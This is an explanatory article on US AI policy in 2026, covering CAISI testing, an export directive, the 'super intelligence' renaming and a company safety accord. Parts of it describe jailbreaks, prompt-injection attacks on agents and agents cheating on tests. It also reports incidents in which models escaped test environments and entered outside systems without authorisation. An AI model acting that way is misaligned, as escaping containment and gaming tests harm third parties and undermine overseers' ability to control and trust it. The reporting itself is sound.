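# Trump's Super Intelligence Force and the US refusal of a G7 group to test frontier AI

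## What frontier AI testing is and who did it before September 2026

In early November 2026 a White House official explained why the United States would not join an AI safety group that France had proposed to the G7, a forum of seven large democracies. Governments in the group would have jointly assessed the most advanced AI models and shared information about risks and incidents. The official said the group had no clearly defined tasks and would create needless bureaucracy, according to Κουνέλη (2026), in *Μπλόκο των ΗΠΑ στη γαλλική πρωτοβουλία για την ασφάλεια της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek account of Politico's reporting. The official pointed instead to the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior US officials that President Trump had announced on 4 October, as Ruberry reported in *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026). "Super intelligence" was by then the US government's term for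 AI. Whether the Force can do what France proposed depends on what that work involves and how much of it American officials were already doing before the Force existed.

### What testers look for

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model that qualifies one year may not the next. The same general-purpose model can write software, answer chemistry questions and summarise contracts. It may also be able to help with a cyberattack, even though nobody designed it to, and the only way to find out is to test it. Pre-release testing does this before the public can use the model.

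Much of this work concerns misuse by people. The US government's main testing office is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency in the Commerce Department. In a March briefing, NIST (2026) described CAISI's national security tests as covering "dual-use" abilities, which serve both good and bad ends, in the cyber, chemical and biological domains. A model that finds software flaws helps both engineers who want to repair them and criminals who want to exploit them, and a model that knows a lot of biology might speed up work on a vaccine or a pathogen. A useful test therefore measures how much more a person can do with the model than with the tools they already have, rather than just listing what the model knows.

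Testers also have to measure a model's dangerous abilities separately from its safeguards. Companies train their models to decline dangerous requests, and they add classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block it when it looks harmful. A model that refuses everything during a test may still have the dangerous ability, so developers often give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, as the agency wrote in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. In a separate test, called red-teaming, people attack the safeguards on purpose. A way round them is called a "jailbreak". Narrow jailbreaks unlock a single behaviour, while a universal one unlocks a whole class of them.

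Another risk is that a model acts outside the limits its operators set. This arises mostly with agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own using email, files or a web browser. An outsider can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in something it will read. To study this, CAISI built a replica of an office software suite, filled it with thousands of realistic files, and wrote a search program that keeps improving its attacks until one works. Testing with only a fixed list of known attacks tends to make a model look safer than it would be against an attacker who adapts. According to NIST, the program found strong attacks against leading models, and Chinese models were much more vulnerable than American ones.

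Agents also break rules with no outsider involved. CAISI has published research on agents that cheat on standardised tests to score higher, which makes the scores less reliable. An agent reaching computers outside its test environment counts as an incident, as does any case in which a model causes harm. France wanted governments to report these incidents to each other.

### Companies, auditors and governments

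The developer tests the model first. Its staff have access to the model throughout training and can change it when they find a problem, but they have a launch date and a commercial reason to conclude that it is ready.

An outside auditor, such as the non-profit METR, has no product to launch, but the company usually decides how long it gets with the model and how much it may publish. Government evaluators can draw on classified knowledge of weapons and of what hostile states are attempting, which companies and outside auditors lack. In the United States, they too get access to the model by agreement with the company.

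All of these testers may work on the same model. Before releasing Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the AI company Anthropic had its own teams, several private organisations, the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute spend thousands of hours in total attacking the model's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Testers also work together. CAISI has access to private test sets through research agreements with METR, the think tank RAND, the biosecurity group SecureBio and others.

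### CAISI and TRAINS

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute under President Biden. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI in June 2025, and by November 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). Lutnick made it industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial AI. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave it seventeen tasks, by NIST's count.

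In November 2024 the institute set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it chairs, to draw on other agencies' expertise in areas such as nuclear weapons and nerve agents. A measurement agency lacks that expertise and should not try to develop it from scratch. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members as the Defense Department, including the National Security Agency (NSA); the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories; Homeland Security, including its cyber-defence agency CISA; and the National Institutes of Health. CAISI obtains the model from the company, specialists from these agencies help design and run the tests, and the findings go to the parts of government that can use them. More than ten agencies were taking part by May 2026.

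CAISI gets the models through agreements with developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed theirs in August 2024, and CAISI later renegotiated both to fit the Trump administration's priorities, as MeriTalk reported. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed on 5 May 2026. CAISI's agreements with frontier labs have given it access to models before and after release and waived the terms of service so that its staff may jailbreak them. CAISI shares its results with the company in confidence. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, though that total also includes work done after release.

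CAISI runs a real testing programme, with access that few outsiders get. Its weak point is enforcement. NIST wrote of "voluntary product improvements", and nothing in its account of the agreements lets CAISI hold back a model after a bad result. CAISI's stated focus areas also go beyond safety. They include spreading AI through the American economy, tracking the competition with China, and shaping conditions abroad so that other countries adopt American AI. That last task makes CAISI an odd fit for neutral testing on behalf of several governments, however good its technical work.

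### The June order

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Most of it concerns defending computer systems. For instance, it called for a clearinghouse where government and industry would find software flaws and coordinate repairs. Section 3, on frontier models, gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to work with other agencies to set up a testing process and a scheme for early access.

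The testing process is classified and covers only cyber abilities, not chemical or biological risks. The NSA's director decides which models score high enough to become "covered frontier models", the only category the order defines. The Commerce Department has a consulting role through NIST's director, but the order does not mention CAISI, the department's testing office.

The early access scheme is voluntary. A developer can ask whether a model under development qualifies, and can then give the government access to it "for a period of up to 30 days" before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, and the partners use the model to secure their own systems. Thirty days is the maximum, with no minimum, and the period ends when the partners get the model. The public may get it later.

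Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. The White House repeated the point in its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The disclaimer limits only what officials may read into Section 3. Section 5 preserves every power that agencies already hold under other laws, and the Commerce Department appears to have used one of those powers ten days later.

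### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of organisations that use it to defend their systems.

At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department. The ban covered Anthropic employees who were not US citizens, as Fortune (2026) also reported. The ban took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers that evening. Its other models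 stayed available.

The government never published the letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis. That law lets Commerce privately tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular activity, and Commerce has done so fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to specific buyers in China. An order covering every foreigner in the world, for a product that had faced no export controls the day before, was unprecedented.

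Anthropic understood the reason to be that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards against cyber misuse. It complied but objected, arguing that the bypass was narrow and exposed a capability that other companies' public models already had. If that were enough to recall a product, it argued, hardly any developer could release a new model. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a legal process with clear, public rules, and said this action did not meet that standard.

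Officials did have a report of a weakness in a very capable model three days after its launch, and under a voluntary system they had no way to pause it while they investigated. Just Security's analysis concedes that, without broader AI safety rules, a private, one-off order may have been Commerce's only option. But because the letter is secret, outsiders can't check whether the danger justified the response, and most of the technical detail comes from Anthropic, the aggrieved party.

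The two sides spent the following two weeks reviewing the evidence. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported method in more than 99% of cases but also refused more harmless coding requests. On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. Commerce lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June after a review, as Miller reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026), and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July.

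CAISI researchers took part in the review, testing both the old safeguards and the new ones, and agreed that both were extremely strong, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). If that report is fair, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards over which the model had just lost its licence-free status. The government had also helped to test those safeguards before launch. Neither round of testing settled whether the model could stay on the market. Anthropic attributed part of the trouble to the lack of an agreed standard among governments for how serious a jailbreak must be before they act. The company began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It also promised US officials earlier access to its models, and computing power to test them.

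### How the G7 works

The directive had cut off the citizens of every American ally. As written, it also covered the British government testers who had examined Fable 5 before launch. Both models were still offline when G7 leaders met in Evian, France, in mid-June.

The G7 consists of the United States, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan, and the European Union also takes part. It has no founding treaty or permanent staff. Its members adopt texts by consensus, not by vote, and those texts are not legally binding. For that reason, Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) urged leaders to give any common AI standards some force. According to the G7 Research Group, the leaders at Evian agreed unanimously on language about impartial evaluations and common methods of assessment.

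The G7 presidency rotates each year, and France holds it for 2026. The holder hosts the meetings and steers the agenda. On 29 May, the French government hosted the members' digital ministers in Paris, with guests from Brazil, India, Kenya, South Korea and Switzerland. A presidency can also publish its own conclusions when the members have not approved a joint text, as France did after a ministers' call in October, but it cannot commit other countries. If one member refuses to take part, the other six can still cooperate, but they need its consent to act as the G7. If that member is the United States, they also lose the government with the closest access to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

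## How the US government came to say "super intelligence" instead of "AI"

On 22 September 2026, three months after Evian, Trump told the UN General Assembly in New York that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control artificial intelligence, which he said was now "officially called super intelligence", according to Borenstein (2026), in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*. A week later the new name was policy for the whole executive branch, and five days after that it was in the title of the Force.

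### The speech at the United Nations

Less than an hour earlier, UN Secretary-General António Guterres had asked for "responsible pacing of AI" and more safeguards, and said that machines must never make life-and-death decisions. He was drawing on a new brief in which a UN scientific panel warned of a slight but real chance of catastrophic and irreversible harm. The panel took its evidence from an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. France wanted governments to report incidents of this kind to each other.

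Trump replied by comparing warnings about AI to warnings about climate change, as *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address* (Kovac, 2026) also reported. He argued that the people who now say AI will kill everyone are the same ones who said global warming would kill everyone within 12 years. Borenstein traces the 12 years to a 2018 UN report on the danger of passing 1.5 degrees Celsius of warming, but that report did not forecast that everyone would die. Although he renamed AI in the same speech, Trump also mocked his opponents for switching from "global warming" to "climate change", which he took as a sign that their predictions had failed.

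According to Nwafor (2026), in *UNGA*, Trump's reason for the new name was that he thought "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. The word can mean fake, as in artificial flowers, but it can also mean made by people, as in artificial light, which is real light. Trump's objection applies only to the first meaning, though he may be right that many people hear it that way.

Trump said official US documents would switch to the term "super intelligence", and he promised to encourage the technology rather than rein it in (Stan, 2026, *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*). Leaders who spoke after him still said "artificial intelligence", and Trump himself said "AI" again in the same speech.

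The next day his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, presented a more careful version of the argument to the UN Security Council. According to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), he argued that governments should avoid creating new international governance structures that could constrain innovation. He pointed to existing US work on model testing, cybersecurity and harmful uses of the technology.

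Kratsios's argument applies more directly to the French proposal than Trump's does. Trump had rejected a scheme to *control* AI, and a group that tests models and shares reports doesn't control anyone. Kratsios objected to new international structures in general, so his argument could also cover a testing group if joint testing is thought to slow companies down. He also offered America's own programmes as the alternative, much as the White House official did six weeks later when explaining why the US refused to join the G7 group.

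### From the speech to the order

After the speech, Trump asked his followers on Truth Social, his social network, to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". Of the more than 50,000 votes, 65% went to "super intelligence", according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026). The vote is very weak evidence of what Americans want, because the voters were Trump followers who chose to take part and neither option kept the existing name. Stanciuc notes that the order cites no other consultation.

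Trump signed the order, Executive Order 14434, on Tuesday 29 September. The White House published it online as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). On the same day, he and six AI companies signed the Accord, a separate document that Stanciuc's report conflates with the order.

### What the order requires

The main instruction requires executive departments and agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". It covers official letters, public statements, websites, reports, policy papers and other documents that are not statutes.

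Agencies must do this "to the maximum extent permitted by law", which limits the order a lot. An executive order is an instruction from the President to the officials who work under him, and it can't amend an Act of Congress. The existing federal definition of AI, for example, is in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act. The Act will keep its name and wording until Congress changes them, and officials who cite it have to use the old term.

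The same goes for the laws that authorise much of the government's work on AI. Wiley expects the administration to seek changes to the CHIPS and Science Act, a law on chip-making and research, and to the provisions behind AI research at the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation, and behind NIST's work on AI standards. For now, NIST has to write "super intelligence" in its publications, while the law that authorises the work says "artificial intelligence".

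The order also applies only to new material. Agencies may leave existing regulations, contracts, grants, historical documents and earlier presidential actions unchanged. The June order, for instance, still has "Artificial Intelligence" in its title.

The order gave Kratsios 60 days, until 28 November, to submit draft legislation with a federal definition of "super intelligence". *AI by any other name?* (Dickey, 2026), an analysis for privacy and AI governance professionals, notes that his submission also had to address possible changes to references to AI in existing statutes and any further action the President might take. In the meantime, the order uses the existing legal definition of AI, so the new name covers the same systems as the old one.

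For the same reason, the order on its own gives agencies no new power over AI and imposes no new duties on developers. The change of term doesn't allow CAISI to demand a model from a developer.

The change does make paperwork harder. Wiley expects the new term to spread into guidance, calls for bids and other purchasing documents. A company that sells software to a federal agency may have a current contract that says "AI" and a next one that says "SI", while the state laws it has to follow still say "AI". Dickey advises such companies not to simply replace one term with the other, because the two may refer to the same systems in some settings and not in others.

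Wiley sees a similar problem with international industry standards, which also use the term "AI". American officials who work with allies on the common assessment methods endorsed at Evian now have to translate between "super intelligence" and "AI", which is a minor inconvenience.

### How agencies carried it out

By 2 October, NIST had posted a notice that it was working to bring the new term into its communications. Its testing office, CAISI, later took the new name ending in "Super Intelligence". In guidance of 14 October, the Energy Department told staff that the order applied to the department's official materials but that they didn't need to update anything already published, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Pledges to Ban 'AI' Term, While Existing Order Covers Federal Agencies* (2026).

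Giella (2026) found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that by early December officials were mostly complying, but "AI" still appeared in memos and on the websites of several large departments. The State Department's web page on Pax Silica, an initiative to secure the AI supply chain, calls it the department's "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" but uses "AI" four times further down.

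The Energy Department did something similar when it announced research awards to "advance the frontiers of Super Intelligence for science". Half of the 12 Office of Science projects in the announcement have "AI" in their names, including AI-extended Interfacial Separations (AXIS).

Even the White House was inconsistent. Its *Fact Sheet* (2026) explaining the order appeared on a website whose menu still included "Lead the World in AI" and a link to AI.gov.

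Giella treats the mixture as confusion and compares it with what followed Trump's orders renaming the Gulf of Mexico and the Department of Defense. Some of it probably is confusion, but some follows from the order, which lets agencies leave old material unchanged. A partly rewritten page can therefore contain both terms without breaking any rule. The Energy Department's announcement is harder to excuse because it was new. Most likely, the department changed its own sentences and left the researchers' project titles as they were.

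### Beyond the executive branch

Trump wanted more than the order could require. On 8 October he posted on Truth Social that people still saying "artificial intelligence" were "the enemy". Every other government at the UN still used the term, as did most of the companies that had just signed the Accord and, judging by their websites, several of his own departments.

Trump went further in a post on 27 October, calling the old term inaccurate and urging *The Wall Street Journal* to use "SI". He wrote that his administration would remove "artificial intelligence" from relevant documents "and everything else" "in short order". EconoTimes pointed out that he gave no date and didn't say how anyone would enforce the change. He also didn't define "everything else". The order covers executive departments and agencies, so newspapers don't have to follow it.

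California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed his own order on 30 September, the day after Trump's, directing state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence", "notwithstanding any rebranded or different terminology used by the federal government". Many of the leading AI companies are based in California, so they now deal with state and federal governments that use different names for their products.

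Congress may not adopt the term either. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, wrote on 1 December that from the following year Congress would not call AI "SI", except for a frontier language model that had reached superintelligence or come close to it. Lieu presented this as a guarantee, which one member can't give, but his objection matters because Kratsios's definition can't become law without Congress.

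### The argument over motives

The White House's main defence of the new name is that it describes the technology better. The order says that frontier systems have gone well beyond imitating people or automating single pieces of their thinking, and that they amplify human ingenuity and let Americans do things in science and medicine that used to be impossible. The fact sheet adds that the old name implies tools that merely copy human thinking. That name dates from 1955, when the computer scientist John McCarthy used it in a proposal for a research workshop at Dartmouth College, and the technology has changed a great deal since then.

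National pride is also part of the reason for the new term. The order credits "American innovators" with these technologies and describes the "limitless opportunities" they create for the American people.

Some people in the industry agree with the change, including Guy Zidkia, who runs a company called mylo AI. He told Giella that the new term acknowledges where the technology is already heading, from specialised programs towards more versatile systems. This is a weaker claim than the one in the order, because a term that fits where the technology is heading may not fit what it is today.

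The White House's argument rests on frontier systems, but the order renames everything the law counts as AI, including any machine-based system, however modest, that makes predictions or recommendations towards goals people have set. If the order had reserved "super intelligence" for the most capable models, the name would have marked a real difference, though critics could still have called it premature. Lieu's exception comes closer to marking that difference than the order does.

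Critics see the new name as marketing. Politico, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), described the order as an effort to rebrand the technology "amid calls to rein in its development". Newsom makes the same charge in his own order, using the word "rebranded".

There is good evidence for the first half of Politico's description, that the change was a rebranding. Trump complained that "artificial" sounded bad and tested the replacement with a vote among his supporters. The order then changed the name but not the legal category. The second half, about calls to rein in the technology, is harder to establish. Trump announced the name while rejecting international control, right after Guterres had asked for more safeguards. He may have been trying to change the subject, or he may just have wanted a new name, since he likes renaming things.

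A related complaint is that the government has adopted a term preferred by the companies selling the technology. Giella notes that chief executives use it in their essays, and the six companies signed an accord with "Super Intelligence" in its title. But companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic usually write it as one word and use it for a hypothetical system that exceeds human abilities. If the government applies the term to products already on sale, it makes them sound more capable than they are.

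The new name may not reassure anyone, though. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has warned that it is hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people. Senator Bernie Sanders wants Congress to ban superintelligence altogether. To anyone who has followed that debate, Trump's new name for AI sounds identical to the name of what people fear most. Trump still prefers it, and on 4 December he called it "a much more accurate term", but he also said the technology "might be too super" at times and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that".

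## What the new term means in law and in research

Trump maintains that "super intelligence" is the more accurate term, but that depends on what it refers to. In federal documents, it refers to everything American law already counts as artificial intelligence. Researchers use almost the same word for a machine that would outthink people at nearly everything.

### The statutory definition

The renaming order takes its definition from *15 U.S.C. § 9401*, which defines terms used in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. Paragraph 3 defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that can, for goals set by humans, make "predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments".

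A second sentence describes how these systems work. They use input from machines and people to perceive their surroundings, turn those perceptions into a model through automated analysis, and use the model to work out options for information or action. Lawyers could argue over whether these steps are extra requirements or just a description of how AI usually works.

Neither sentence is about how capable the system is. The definition does not include a minimum amount of computing power, a required range of skills or a comparison with human performance.

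Most of the first sentence comes from a 2019 definition by the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies that includes every G7 member. In 2023 the OECD added "content" to its list of outputs to make clear that the definition covers systems that write text or draw pictures. The American statute still has the older list.

Trump used this definition under a different name less than two years earlier. His AI order of 23 January 2025, which CustomsMobile reprints, cites the same paragraph to define "artificial intelligence".

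### A spam filter, a hurricane model and a frontier model

A spam filter, for example, has a goal set by its makers, which is to keep junk out of the inbox. It uses a statistical model, learned from messages that users marked as junk, to estimate whether each new message is junk, and it moves the likely ones to another folder. That decision changes a virtual environment, so the filter counts as Super Intelligence. A simpler filter that only blocks words on a list somebody typed in might not count, because no automated analysis produced the list.

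A hurricane-forecasting model that has learned from decades of weather records also counts. Forecasters set the goal, satellites and weather stations supply the input, and the output is a prediction of the storm's path and strength. Officials order evacuations because of the forecast, which probably satisfies "influencing" even though the forecast does not affect the storm. Older forecasting programs, which calculate the weather from physical equations that scientists wrote, are harder to classify.

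A frontier model also meets the definition. Developers and users set its goals, it takes in text and images, and it answers questions or acts as an agent. A language model writes an essay by predicting one piece of text after another. The same model also makes many recommendations and decisions, so it would qualify even if an essay didn't count as a prediction, a doubt the OECD addressed in 2023.

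So the order gives the same name to a frontier model and a spam filter. The government has a separate category for the strongest models, the "covered frontier models" of the June order, but Trump tied the new name to the 2020 definition.

### The research meaning

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave an early and influential account of the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a better one still, and so on. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough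 to tell them how to keep it under control.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom did the most to popularise the current word, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He defined a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". A small lead over people is not enough. Bostrom gave the example of a chess program, which doesn't qualify however well it plays because it is only clever at chess.

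The hurricane model fails for the same reason, even if it beats every human forecaster, and the spam filter fails too. The frontier model has the breadth that the others lack. It outperforms experts at some kinds of intellectual work but still does worse than them at others, so it falls short of "virtually all", though by how much is disputed.

AI companies mostly keep to the research meaning, although Giella notes that their definitions differ slightly. Zidkia, the chief executive who welcomed the government's new term, defines superintelligence as surpassing "the best human minds across virtually every field", which is close to Bostrom's wording. The government's term covers spam filters, which don't meet that standard, and Zidkia himself calls superintelligence the next stage of AI. Wang's warning about losing control also covered unconstrained "recursive self-improvement", meaning AI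 that builds better AI, a process Good described in 1965.

Since the order, though, some executives have used the term in the government's sense. Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026), a running log of what followed the order, records two examples. Michael Dell, who runs the computer maker Dell, titled a product post "Trusted Infrastructure for Super Intelligence" the day after Trump signed the order. On 2 October Elon Musk wrote that "Super Intelligence (fka AI) is now acing accounting tests". Musk may have been joking, but his sentence only makes sense with the government's meaning, because passing an accounting test would be unremarkable for Good's ultraintelligent machine.

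The White House had time to notice the clash. Within a day of the UN speech, Croxton (2026) pointed out in *'Super Intelligence'* that Trump was rebranding AI with "an existing term of art". Tech Times UK made the same point in *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Rebrand Creates A Bigger AI Problem* (2026) on 23 September, six days before Trump signed the order.

### The deadline of 28 November

The borrowed definition is temporary. Kratsios had until 28 November to draft a permanent one, along with conforming amendments, which change the wording of other laws to match. Stanciuc describes this as a definition for Congress, but according to Inside the Suits, the order has Kratsios send the draft to the President, who can decide what to do with it. Kratsios could therefore have met the deadline without anyone outside the White House seeing the text.

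It is unclear whether he did, or what he proposed. On 6 December, eight days after the deadline, Giella wrote that the term's definition was still causing confusion.

The simplest draft would keep the 2020 definition and change only the name. Statutes and agency documents could then use the same term again, but the law would conflict with the research meaning. Kratsios could instead reserve "super intelligence" for the most capable systems and keep "artificial intelligence" for the rest, which is close to Ted Lieu's position. But Trump would have to reverse his instruction to use the new name for all AI, and somebody would have to decide how capable a system must be to qualify.

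Wiley expected the draft to build on the themes of Kratsios's speech to the Security Council, such as economic growth, scientific discovery and national competitiveness. These are reasons to want the technology, but they don't help anyone decide whether a particular program qualifies.

The conforming amendments will take more than replacing one term with another, because federal law has more than one definition of AI. A 2018 defence law has its own five-part definition, which includes systems that learn from experience. Later Acts on the government's own use of AI cite the 2018 definition, but the renaming order uses only the 2020 one. Kratsios would have to merge the two, pick one, or give both the same new name.

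### The bill to ban superintelligence

While Trump was renaming AI, Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, were trying to ban superintelligence. Their bill would also create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), published on 23 September, the day after the UN speech. Sanders wanted the subject in the midterm campaign, saying, "Candidates have got to start talking about it now" (quoted in Wu, 2026, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*).

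The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act has not become law. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development, according to the magazine Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026). It would also outlaw systems with certain listed "precursor" traits. Including precursors makes sense because, if Good was right about the intelligence explosion, a ban that applied only once a superintelligence existed would come too late. But the list may also cover models already on the market, which is the complaint in Reason's title.

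Both sides of that argument assume that superintelligence is one kind of AI and that the law can distinguish it from other kinds, but the renaming order makes no such distinction.

If Congress passed the Sanders–Casar bill and also gave all AI the name "super intelligence", one Act would ban superintelligence while another used nearly the same word for all AI, including spam filters. Courts could probably cope, because a definition normally applies only to its own Act or chapter, and section 9401 opens with the words "In this chapter". Other people would find it harder. An agency explaining the ban would have to tell companies that Super Intelligence is legal unless it is superintelligence, which would sound contradictory at a hearing because the two terms are pronounced the same.

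Writers already mix up the two spellings. Giella writes the government's term as one word. Dickey's analysis for corporate advisers spells it as one word in the summary and two in the main text.

On 6 November, Trump posted that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence (SI)". In the government's sense of the term, this means that he likes AI, but in the research sense he was endorsing the machine that Sanders wants to ban. He added that he would work with states that want to become rich "by having them", which doesn't fit either sense and may refer to data centres.

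Casar has since made a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason. Such a ban wouldn't need the word "superintelligence", because it would prohibit a way of developing AI.

### Does the name matter if the definition stays the same?

A defender of the order can answer that none of this has any legal effect. Wiley and Dickey both conclude, correctly, that the order leaves the reach of existing law unchanged. Legislatures can attach a definition to almost any word. California can protect bumblebees as "fish" because its definition of fish includes invertebrates, a reading that an appeals court upheld in 2022. A definition of "Super Intelligence" can likewise include a spam filter.

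But courts sometimes consider a term's ordinary meaning even when a law defines it. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), federal prosecutors had charged a woman under a chemical weapons law for spreading toxic chemicals on a rival's car door, mailbox and doorknob. The law's definition of a chemical weapon, read literally, covered what she did. The Supreme Court ruled in her favour, partly because people wouldn't ordinarily call that using a chemical weapon. The Court said the ordinary meaning of a defined term is particularly relevant when the definition is much broader than the term suggests.

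*Bond* is a limited precedent, because the Court was also worried about federal prosecutors taking over ordinary local crime. Still, calling a spam filter a super intelligence is an even bigger stretch. If Congress enacted the new name with the old definition, the maker of a modest program could argue that Congress can't have meant to include it. That argument would be much weaker under a law that used the term "artificial intelligence". Changing the name alone could therefore narrow a law in practice.

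This can only happen if Congress adopts the term. Until then, the order's defender is right about the courts, but the new name already affects how officials work. Under the order, the executive branch "will not acknowledge the usage" of the old terms "in any applicable setting". Nobody has explained what that means for a company whose filing uses "AI" because the relevant statute does. The order applies only as far as the law permits, so an agency can't lawfully reject a valid filing for using the old term, but its staff still have to work out how to reply.

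Inside the Suits noticed that the White House fact sheet also applies the new name to the previous administration's policies, calling them "SI policies". A future reader who knows only the research meaning could conclude that President Biden had regulated superintelligence.

The Super Intelligence Force's name has the same ambiguity. France wanted a group specifically to assess frontier models. Under the order's definition, the Force's name covers everything from spam filters to those models, while in the research sense it covers nothing that exists yet. The name therefore doesn't show what the Force is for.

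## The safety accord six companies signed on 29 September

The events that led to the Force began in the summer of 2026, when AI companies started disclosing that models had reached computers outside the test environments where staff were evaluating them. By 6 August, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each reported at least one such incident. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says that by the end of September Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got onto the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. OpenAI's incidents included the one at Hugging Face that the UN panel cited and another involving an Australian health system.

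Developers use test environments so that a model can try something dangerous, such as attacking a computer system, without hurting anyone. The tests themselves caused these incidents, so a rule that applied only when a company released a model would not have prevented them.

Some developers responded by calling for slower progress on frontier models. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as the loudest of them. On 29 September, the day Trump met the companies at the White House, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. According to Duball, the newspaper had seen company emails in which executives pushed for faster testing, and the testing then went ahead without proper security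 checks.

### The document and its signatories

The document from the meeting is headed "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", but Trump published it on Truth Social as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to the Center for AI Safety newsletter *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). He signed the renaming order the same day. The Accord is one page long, with the signatures on a second page.

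Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Jensen Huang for the chip-maker Nvidia. Elon Musk signed for xAI, which belongs to his company SpaceX. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for the company. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was presenting new products at its developer conference that day. Trump also signed. Microsoft and Amazon did not, although Microsoft had agreed in May to let CAISI test its models.

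The signatories start from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", quoted in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). They commit each company to "four layers of controls and audits".

These layers of oversight for AI models resemble those large companies use for their accounts. Staff keep the books under internal controls, an internal audit team checks that staff follow them, an outside firm audits the result, and a board committee oversees everyone. US law has required listed companies to do most of this since 2002, when Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal. No similar law requires the Accord's checks.

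### Internal controls

Each company promises "robust internal controls" to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (how closely a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend) during training and deployment. The monitoring has to cover "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", according to the wording in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. The controls must also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The summer's incidents probably prompted that clause, which isn't limited to training and deployment and so should cover tests as well.

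The company's own staff run these controls and report to the board committee. They have no duty to tell the government or the public what they find. The Accord does not define "robust" or set a level of danger at which a company must stop. If staff notice that a model has become good at designing pathogens, the company decides for itself whether that is one of the "issues" it has promised to fix.

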